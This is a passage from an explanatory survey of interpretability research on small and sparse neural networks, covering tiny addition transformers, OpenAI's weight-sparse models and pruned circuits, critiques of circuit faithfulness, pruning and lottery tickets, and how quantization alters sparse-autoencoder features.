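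ARC has since made more progress on networks with random weights. Its method for MLPs starts with statistics of the inputs, such as the mean and variance, and calculates the corresponding statistics layer by layer. An ARC researcher, giving his own view in mid-2026, wrote that this often does much better than sampling. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the method. But these networks are untrained, so they contain no learned algorithm to explain. The same researcher wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which the estimate depends on identifying structure. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs because they use the same weights at every step.

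### The smallest network that can add

AlgZoo's researchers start with small networks and try to explain them. In AdderBoard, a contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs, entrants instead look for the smallest transformer that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. Every entrant already knows how to do this task, unlike in contests that cap the size of a language model. A valid entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right.

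Papailiopoulos first gave the same instructions to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-written one had 10, both with perfect test scores. Smaller networks may exist in other contests, such as the one in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. A hand-written network can be smaller because its author only has to show that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them.

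These records depend on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a number once even if several parts of the network share it, and doesn't count position codes that come from a fixed formula. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* discusses this choice for a hand-written entry with 36 parameters. Counting every nonzero value in the entry's matrices gives 95, but leaving out those that only copy a number unchanged gives 36. Variants of the design would have 28, about 22 or about 12 parameters, depending on the position codes and on whether the token embeddings count. In *TinyAdder*, the code for the 36-parameter version, a value that goes to several outputs also counts only once.

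One of the numbers left out of the count is important to the addition. It is the logarithm of 10, which sets the rate at which attention to a marker falls with distance, so that the attention shrinks tenfold with each digit, as place values do. The designer concedes that this rate should arguably count as a parameter. The network also holds the whole sum in one activation, which requires 64-bit numbers because 32-bit ones are accurate to only about seven digits. By contrast, the ten weights of ARC's ten-parameter network include every number that determines its output, so it is not comparable with a ten-parameter AdderBoard entry.

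### How a 57-parameter network adds

*MicroAdder* (Arseniy Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with only 57 parameters, five fewer than the leaderboard's record in mid-April. Zarechnev wrote the paper with Claude and calls it a weekend project on the project's page, under his username, evindor. It is still a useful example because it lists every parameter and explains most of the design choices.

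The network reads each number backwards, so 27 + 15 becomes 7, 2 and then 5, 1, and it writes the answer in the same order. Its residual stream has two numbers for the digit and three for its position. Corresponding digits, such as the ones digits of both inputs and the answer, share a position code. The attention head uses only these codes to determine which positions it attends to, so it can find the digits it needs whatever their values. The head's output matrix has rank one, so everything it adds to the stream must fit into a single number. Two MLP neurons then adjust the result for carries, and the network outputs the digit whose representation best matches the final state.

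How it detects carries is less clear. If X and Y are the digits at one place and Z is the answer's digit there, then

X + Y − Z = 10 × (carry out) − (carry in)

The left side is 9 or 10 if there is a carry to the next place, and 0 or −1 if there isn't. For 7 + 5 with an answer digit of 2, it is 10, so the next digit needs an extra 1. A network with access to its previous answer digit would only have to check whether this quantity was large to detect a carry. Zarechnev says in one passage that the network predicts carries by looking ahead at the input digits, but in another that it passes them along through its earlier answers. One could distinguish these two explanations by changing an answer digit after the network outputs it and seeing whether the next digit changes.

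*Understanding Addition in Transformers* reports that a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers handles each digit separately and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. The parts of Zarechnev's network are much less able to specialise like this because he forced them to share weights.

| Part of the network | Learned parameters | What the designer decided |
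|---|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 3 | The ten digits are evenly spaced on a circle |
| Digit positions | 0 | A fixed spiral gives matching digits the same code |
| Special positions | 6 | Other special positions are fixed at zero |
| Queries and keys | 13 | They share a matrix and differ by a rotation |
| Attention output | 10 | It has rank one |
| First MLP matrix | 10 | There are two neurons and no biases |
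| Shared matrix | 10 | It provides the attention values, the MLP's output and the final answer |
| Rescaling | 5 | Three steps share the same weights |

These decisions replace numbers that the network would otherwise have to learn. For example, a table of two coordinates for each digit would take 20 parameters, while a circle takes three. Some decisions came from earlier training. A version with 74 parameters learned a radius of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17 for the position spiral. The 57-parameter version fixes them at 3.5 and 0.15, and neither counts towards its size.

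Zarechnev went from 242 parameters to 57 in twelve steps, and often could not tell in advance which changes would work. Sharing the rescaling weights failed with a residual stream six numbers wide but worked with one five wide. The last step, from 67 to 57, used one matrix for three jobs. It also changed the solution that training found, so an explanation of the 67-parameter network would not necessarily apply to the smaller one. Sharing the matrix makes its weights harder to interpret, since changing one weight to see what it does affects all three jobs.

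The choice of training examples also helped. A carry passes through a place only if the digits there add up to 9, which happens for one in ten random pairs, so the chance that it passes through eight particular places in a row is one in 100 million. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples carry-heavy, then gradually reduced the share to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. He also started with short numbers. With more carry-heavy examples and a fixed schedule, all three random starts succeeded for the 74-parameter version, compared with about one in ten for a similar network under his earlier method. For the 57-parameter version, he lists only one successful start.

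That network got all 10,010 test sums right, including ten chosen as difficult cases. But there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of inputs, and 10,000 random sums without a mistake show only that the error rate is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rare errors would take a proof or a mechanistic estimate.

### Whether smallness was enough

Only the ten-parameter network has an explanation that clearly meets ARC's standard, and the 32-parameter network comes close. The 432-parameter network does not yet have one, despite its small size. But AlgZoo is new, and ARC argues that researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, so the missing explanation may be due as much to limited effort as to the difficulty of the problem.

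Parameter count is also a poor guide to which networks researchers can explain. Gross and colleagues' networks have 19 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter recurrent network, but each consists of a single attention head that does one thing in one step. The recurrent network applies its 256 recurrent weights ten times, so small errors in an explanation of one step can grow in the next.

Different standards can also rank the same explanation differently. The proof's figure of 95.3% underestimates the network's accuracy by about 4.6 points. Testing the network on a single random input would usually give a closer estimate, with a typical error of about 2.8 points. But the proof guarantees that the accuracy is at least 95.3%, which no amount of random sampling can do.

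Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses may be satisfied with much less. By that standard, the modular addition network is well understood despite its size, and Keane's account of the 432-parameter network is substantial progress. ARC's standard is stricter about numerical precision but doesn't require that people understand the explanation, which could be as long and unreadable as the network. A method that met ARC's challenge might therefore estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy well without showing people how the network finds the second-largest number.

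## Networks with few nonzero weights

Most of the neurons that ARC couldn't explain in its 432-parameter network have dense connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried removing connections instead of neurons. Their language models have thousands of neurons in each layer, but each neuron has only a few nonzero weights. Such a network has few nonzero weights but many parameters in total, so experiments on it can separate the effects of the two.

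These models may also have less superposition. A network that spreads one concept over many neurons needs many weights to write it and read it back, and those weights would use up much of a tight limit.

### Training under a tightening limit

Most of the models follow the design of GPT-2, with eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. They were trained on Python code written by larger language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Training is standard except that, after each step, an extra operation sets all but the largest weights in every matrix (by absolute value) to zero.

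Suppose a matrix may have two nonzero weights out of four, and currently holds 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. An update changes these to 0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0. The extra operation keeps 0.8 and 0.3 and sets −0.2 to zero, so the network has exchanged one connection for another. A deleted weight can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than a weight that would otherwise be kept.

Training starts with a dense network, and the permitted share of nonzero weights falls steadily until about halfway through training, or later for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, the final share is about 1 in 1,000. The limit also covers biases and token embeddings. A separate limit allows only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

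One part of the model stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the scores for the next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning. Storing common pairs there leaves the sparse weights available for other computations.

### From a model to a circuit

To test whether sparse models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code. In one, the model has to predict whether a line ends in a colon, as it does after "while True" but not after "return True". In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

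For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest circuit that still works. It attaches a switch to every node, and a node that is switched off stays frozen at its average activation over the training text. The program then adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes switched on)

where k is the price of a node. A switch is either on or off, so a tiny adjustment usually changes nothing and gives training no direction to follow. The program gets around this by pretending, when it calculates the adjustments, that each switch turns on smoothly. It finally keeps just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the correct token.

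The same switches apply to every example of a task and every token position, so a circuit has to explain the behaviour in general. Some other methods produce a separate circuit for each prompt.

### Closing a string

The simplest published circuit closes a string in Python. If the string began with `("`, the model should end it with `")`, and likewise for single quotes. Each of these two-character sequences is a single token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

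The computation begins in the first MLP block, at the position of the opening quote. One neuron activates positively for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string starts. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the final position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. A positive result makes a double quote more likely, and a negative one makes a single quote more likely.

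As an invented example, suppose there are ten tokens, and the match score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at the other nine. The softmax gives the quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98.

Gao and colleagues checked part of this account on ordinary training text. Replacing the query with a constant increased the model's loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero increased the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore captures about 82% of the query's effect on the loss.

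The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. In a dense model with a stream 2,048 numbers wide, a single neuron has 4,096 edges. The researchers hope that with so few edges, someone could find circuits like this one by inspecting the weights, without choosing a task first. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

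### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. Its circuit begins with a signal that is active at every opening bracket. An attention head then gives nearly equal attention to all the tokens so far, so its output is roughly

(number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

The model uses this average to measure nesting depth. A second head compares it with a threshold using an attention sink, a fixed score included in the softmax alongside the tokens' scores. When the depth signal is strong, the tokens outweigh the sink and the head makes the model predict two brackets. Otherwise, the sink receives nearly all the attention and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

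Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.07, and with one otherwise. In 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20, or 0.05, and a nested list gives 2/20, or 0.10, so the model gets both right. But a nested list in 40 tokens also gives 0.05, so the model would close it with only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list would cause the model to close the list with two brackets instead of one.

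Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. On long lists, the errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

This description of the circuit is simpler than the network itself. Gao and colleagues removed some parts by hand because they seemed redundant, and strengthened the remaining signals to compensate, a step that they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description omits 59 other attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted only three circuits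 by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Two ways to make a network smaller

Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes in a sparse and a dense model. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, so lower capability can't explain the difference. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

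They then varied the total number of parameters and the nonzero count separately.

| Change | Total parameters | Nonzero count | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete more weights | Same | Lower | Worse | Smaller |
| Widen the model | Higher | Same | Better | Smaller |

Deleting weights therefore moves a model along the capability–interpretability frontier, while widening it without adding nonzero weights moves the frontier itself.

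Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 entries of the stream to 1,000 neurons with 20,000 nonzero weights, an average of 20 per neuron. If both widths grow to 4,000 and the nonzero count stays the same, the average falls to five. The larger matrix can use the same connections as the smaller one and leave its other neurons idle, so in principle it can do everything the smaller one can. It can also use separate neurons for functions that had to share one in the smaller matrix.

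In this example, the total number of parameters increases 16-fold, from 1 million to 16 million. The stored file grows much less, because each nonzero weight's position takes only about four more bits. The matrix with fewer total parameters is probably harder to read and less capable. To keep a network understandable, it makes more sense to limit nonzero weights than total parameters, provided the network has plenty of neurons to spread those weights across.

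Training on more text lowered pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also tested whether features were simply on or off, by replacing each activation in a circuit with one of two values. At a fixed total size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights usually degraded less, even though models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits. The data were noisy, and a feature with three levels can still be easy to understand, but a model with the smallest circuits won't necessarily have the simplest features.

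### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

These circuit sizes depend on the pruning program finding computations the complete model uses. Drori (2026) argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that it sometimes finds computations the model doesn't use. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

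Drori then made up a nonsensical task. After text such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit should predict "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. Pruning found about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned it. The ordinary version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

This can happen because choosing nodes is a kind of training. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 2^290 ways to choose 30 of them, so the choice can encode up to about 290 bits. The nonsense task uses ten names and two answers, so assigning an answer to each name takes ten bits. Most choices would do nothing useful, but the pruning program needs to find only one that works.

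Pruning can also change how a model does a sensible task. In one unpruned model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name to choose "he" or "she". The pruned circuit has no queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every word. It still works because the remaining values are close to zero everywhere except at names. Ablating those values in the unpruned model would probably hurt its performance too, so the circuit could pass a test of necessity even though it omits how the head finds the name.

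In a third task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. But every example Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 0.81 on those sentences, so it can't have relied on that rule.

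Part of the problem may come from a step just before the output that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has length 10, with 1 unit pointing towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces that unit to 0.1. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 1 but leaves 0.5 units pointing towards the right answer, the signal after rescaling is five times as strong as before, even though pruning removed half of it. When Drori prevented this by keeping the complete model's scaling factors, circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender names better in one model but worse in another, so this didn't solve the problem.

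Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori now thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Someone apparently on the original team replied to Drori's post that averages usually gave smaller circuits in their experiments. This person also found the examples of nodes changing their behaviour convincing.

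In another reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition says they had seen similar results and attributes them to the kind of cancellation that VPD guards against. They recommend using VPD's remedy of letting an adversary choose which supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that the value of a node that doesn't matter be replaceable with any value the node takes on other text, not only its average. They found this standard much harder to satisfy in early tests.

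Drori's objection is weakest against the bracket counter, because that circuit correctly predicted new mistakes in the complete model. It is more serious for the 16-fold figure, which is an average over tasks whose circuits nobody has examined as closely. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a stricter method. The sparse model may well keep its advantage, since the researchers pruned both kinds of model in the same way.

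### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study one nonzero weight at a time, without first choosing a task or a set of nodes. They set the weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 descriptions of what those places have in common, each as a short Python function. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

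A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and exclude those where it doesn't. Let D be the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere, D_in the increase from removing it only where the description applies, and D_out the increase from removing it only elsewhere. The score is the smaller of

1 − D_out/D and D_in/D

If D is 0.001, D_out is 0.0001 and D_in is 0.00085, the two values are 0.9 and 0.85, and the score is 0.85. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, the description "always" would get a perfect score.

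Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the descriptions, on new text, and under a stricter test. The stricter test required a weight's average score over ten further samples to reliably exceed the passing threshold.

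| Model | Original text | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models' advantage grows as the test gets stricter, so loose descriptions seem to have made the dense models look easier to understand than they are. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, whereas Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python, which may be easier to describe. But Drori's models probably differ in width as well as sparsity. Drori lists the dense model as 128 numbers wide and the sparse model closest to the one in this test as 1,024 wide.

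Even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights fail the strict test. Some may fail because the test is limited: most of the successful descriptions check only one token or its neighbours, so a weight that matters throughout, say, a quotation would be hard to describe. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four networks stayed the same. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with larger effects on the loss pass.

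Testing weights one at a time also puts dense models at a disadvantage. These models spread their computation over many weights, so few weights have much effect alone, and the test can't detect a clear role shared by a group. This makes a dense model hard to interpret weight by weight, but it doesn't rule out an explanation in other units.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which have no effect. This is true but not very informative, because adding a million disconnected weights to a dense network would also raise the share of its parameters that have an explanation, without making the network any easier to understand.

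Describing when a weight matters also does not fully explain what it does. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights respond to different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. These descriptions do not show how later parts of the network use that information.

### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run.

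Skipping the multiplications by zero in a sparse model often doesn't save time. The chips that train language models do most of their arithmetic in units designed for solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program can either multiply all the zeros in the fast units or fetch the nonzero weights individually for the slow ones. Gao and colleagues found the second option faster only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero.

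Training wastes further computation because the program calculates updates even for deleted weights, in case one of them returns, and keeps records for every weight. Better software could reduce the waste, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" but accepts it because weight sparsity guarantees that features have few connections and no interference weights.

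OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable, since making models wider improves the tradeoff between the two. So far the evidence for this comes from small models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. More capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, however few weights they use. Gao and colleagues would like to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and study it for mechanisms that might also appear in the best dense models.

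### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models might help to explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention or MLP block, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and vice versa. The training loss penalises inaccurate translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model and crosses to the other partway through.

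The researchers then found a node in the sparse model that recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quote. They gave both models a string with a double quote, set the node to its single-quote value, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on colons after "while True" had a weaker effect.

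The bridges can therefore carry a feature from one model to the other. These two experiments don't show that the dense model computes the feature with the same circuit, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. They suggest training a bridged model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception, so that it doesn't have to cover everything a large model can do.

Another approach starts from the dense model's weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

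W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If each of 1,000 inputs affects each of 1,000 outputs equally, W needs a million weights, but a single unit needs only 1,000 in A and 1,000 in B. Real matrices aren't this regular, so the method searches for the sparse pair that best reproduces W's output on a sample of text.

Yan and colleagues compared their units with those from transcoders and a version of VPD, after matching how well each replacement preserved the model's predictions. Their method used less than 1% as much text and generally needed fewer connections for a circuit of the same quality. They applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix in that model. They replaced every attention and MLP matrix only in GPT-2 small, and doing so required further training of the nonzero values.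 The units read from and write to the dense model's activations, which may still be polysemantic.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made attention sparser in existing language models by training them further with a penalty on attention between tokens. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer heads and about 100 times fewer edges. Those edges aren't single weights, so this reduction in edges isn't comparable with the 16-fold reduction in Gao and colleagues' models.

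### Many neurons, few of them active

Limiting activations instead of weights may be a more efficient way to get readable neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories, keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP block. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per block, with at most eight active on any token. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per block reached the same loss.

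To compare the two, GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per block scored 66.7%, so extra width alone explains little of the difference. As with the weight-sparse models, the more readable network has more total parameters than the dense model that matches its loss, and it has eight times as many neurons.

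Across 35 models, loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per block divided by the width of the stream, and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The formula comes from very small models and simple text, and in the widest models with the tightest limits, up to 23% of neurons were never or hardly ever active.

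Korznikov and colleagues also found circuits with a median of 12 neurons that reproduced single predictions, such as "eat" after a sentence about a hungry character. They selected each circuit by setting all the other neurons to zero, so these circuits could have the same faults Drori found. When they trained a smaller dense block to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons.

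## Making a network smaller by pruning, distillation and narrow training

Gao and colleagues made their models sparse during training, which took a lot of computation. Starting with an already trained dense network takes less. Pruning deletes parts of that network, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate its outputs. Narrow training doesn't use a large network and instead trains a small one on a single task. Few studies have checked whether the smaller network is easier to understand.

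### Scoring and removing parts

Pruning scores each weight or neuron by its importance to the network, removes the lowest-scoring ones, and usually trains what is left to recover the lost accuracy. This can happen once or be repeated in small steps.

The simplest score for a weight is its absolute value, or magnitude. Wanda, a popular alternative, multiplies the magnitude by the typical size of the weight's input. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its inputs are around 0.1, while another is 0.1 and its inputs are around 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight. Wanda would score the two weights 0.05 and 0.2 and remove the first.

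For whole neurons, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use the change in the average loss L on a task when they ablate the neuron. Measuring this takes a separate test for every neuron. For large models, they estimate it as

|Σ_i (∂L/∂θ_i) × (−θ_i)|

where the sum covers the neuron's weights θ_i, and ∂L/∂θ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with each one. If a neuron has weights of 2 and −1, with rates of 0.01 and 0.03, the estimate is |−0.02 + 0.03| = 0.01. The program needs to calculate the rates only once to score every neuron.

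The estimate is sometimes poor. In Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, the logarithms of the estimated and measured scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for entries of the residual stream.

Pruning individual weights reduces the number of nonzero weights but leaves every neuron in place. Removing whole neurons shrinks the weight matrices, so the savings are easier to realize on ordinary chips.

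### Lottery tickets

Researchers can often delete 90% of a trained network's parameters without hurting its performance, according to MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Do Neural Networks Really Need to Be So Big?* (2021). That suggests they could have trained a much smaller network from the start, though most researchers doubted this for years.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again. The smaller network matched the original's accuracy in a similar number of steps, although finding it required training the full network first. When the remaining weights were given new random values, the smaller network no longer trained successfully. The paper's title reflects the idea that the surviving weights seemed to have drawn lucky starting values.

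A later version of the method resets the weights to their values early in training instead of at the very start. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) applied it to ResNet-50, deleting 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸) were left, and the network was as accurate as before. With about 10% left, it was one percentage point less accurate.

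Other researchers have since proved, under certain assumptions, that a large enough random network contains a smaller network that is fairly accurate without any training. Choosing which weights to delete is therefore itself a form of learning, as when Drori's pruning program found a circuit for a nonsensical task. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that some neurons in lottery-ticket networks respond to simple concepts such as colours as soon as some weights have been deleted and the rest reset.

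The lottery ticket method has to train the full network before it can identify which weights to keep, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a small network.

### The effect of the starting width

If a task needed a fixed number of weights, pruning should leave about the same number whatever the size of the original network. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested this on trained networks of different widths by deleting the smallest weights, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. The table gives the results for fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits.

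| Width, relative to the default | Parameters | Share left after pruning | Number left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 |

After pruning, the widest network kept 32% of its parameters, which is more parameters than the network of width 2 had before pruning. It would have kept only 6% if it had needed no more parameters than the default network. A wide network could use a narrow one's solution and leave its other neurons idle, but training didn't find such solutions.

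The reason is unclear. Weights that start small might stay small, which may partly explain the result for the convolutional networks in the study. But in the first two layers of the wide fully connected networks, weights that started small were less likely than chance to end up small. Wider networks may also give more features their own neurons, which would make them easier to read despite having more weights, but Schoots and colleagues found too little evidence to decide.

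Deleting the smallest weights without retraining is also unlikely to find the smallest network that works, and retraining between rounds would probably allow much more pruning. The figures measure how widely training spread each network's solution across its weights.

### Readability after pruning

Frankle and Bau also counted how many of ResNet-50's units detect a recognisable concept. They compared the part of an image where a unit is highly active with the part that people had labelled as, say, a dog. They classed a unit as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until pruning had removed so many weights that accuracy fell.

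Later results for vision models vary. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) finds that moderate pruning can make a network focus on parts of an image more like people do, while excessive pruning damages the concepts it has learned. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) cites a study of GoogLeNet that found no significant relationship between interpretability and the amount of pruning.

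In the most careful test, *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". A class circuit is a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when all other nodes are fixed at their average values. Deleting 70% of the model's weights left these circuits with about a third as many weights, and deleting 90% left them with about a ninth. But in both cases the circuits included 15.8% of the model's nodes, compared with 15.0% before pruning, and they overlapped with each other as much as before.

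Pruning made the pattern of connections more modular, meaning that the neurons split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. But someone trying to follow a decision would have had just as many nodes to interpret.

Zhang guarded against two of the faults Drori had found by requiring the circuits to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and by preventing the rescaling step from strengthening them. Zhang also pruned a model without retraining it, which cut its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

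Pruning failed to produce smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues' training produced circuits 16 times smaller. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a limit on its connections can organise its computation around a few of them, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that already relies on many. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training the same vision transformer both ways.

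Pruned networks also tolerate ablation poorly. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their average values, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of weights deleted kept about half, and those with 90% deleted kept almost none. This fragility could make the pruned models' circuits look larger than they are. With a different method of ablation, one of two pruned models no longer had clearly larger circuits than the dense model. But none of Zhang's tests found clearly smaller circuits in the pruned models.

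### Old explanations of compressed models

The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, with the spacing set by the largest weight in a group. With 4 bits, the permitted values are the spacing multiplied by each whole number from −8 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the spacing is 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, the spacing would be about 0.0055.

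*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests whether features found in a model before quantization still describe it afterwards. Duan ran both versions of the model on the same text and applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the original to each. A feature "survived" if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B and the change in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss; lower is better).

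| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than before rounding, although almost a fifth of its features had changed. Perplexity alone would have given no reason to doubt the old explanations. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits still had correlations above 0.5, so they were blurred rather than lost. More careful rounding methods would probably do less damage. When Duan pruned the models to about the same perplexity as at 6 bits, largely the same features changed.

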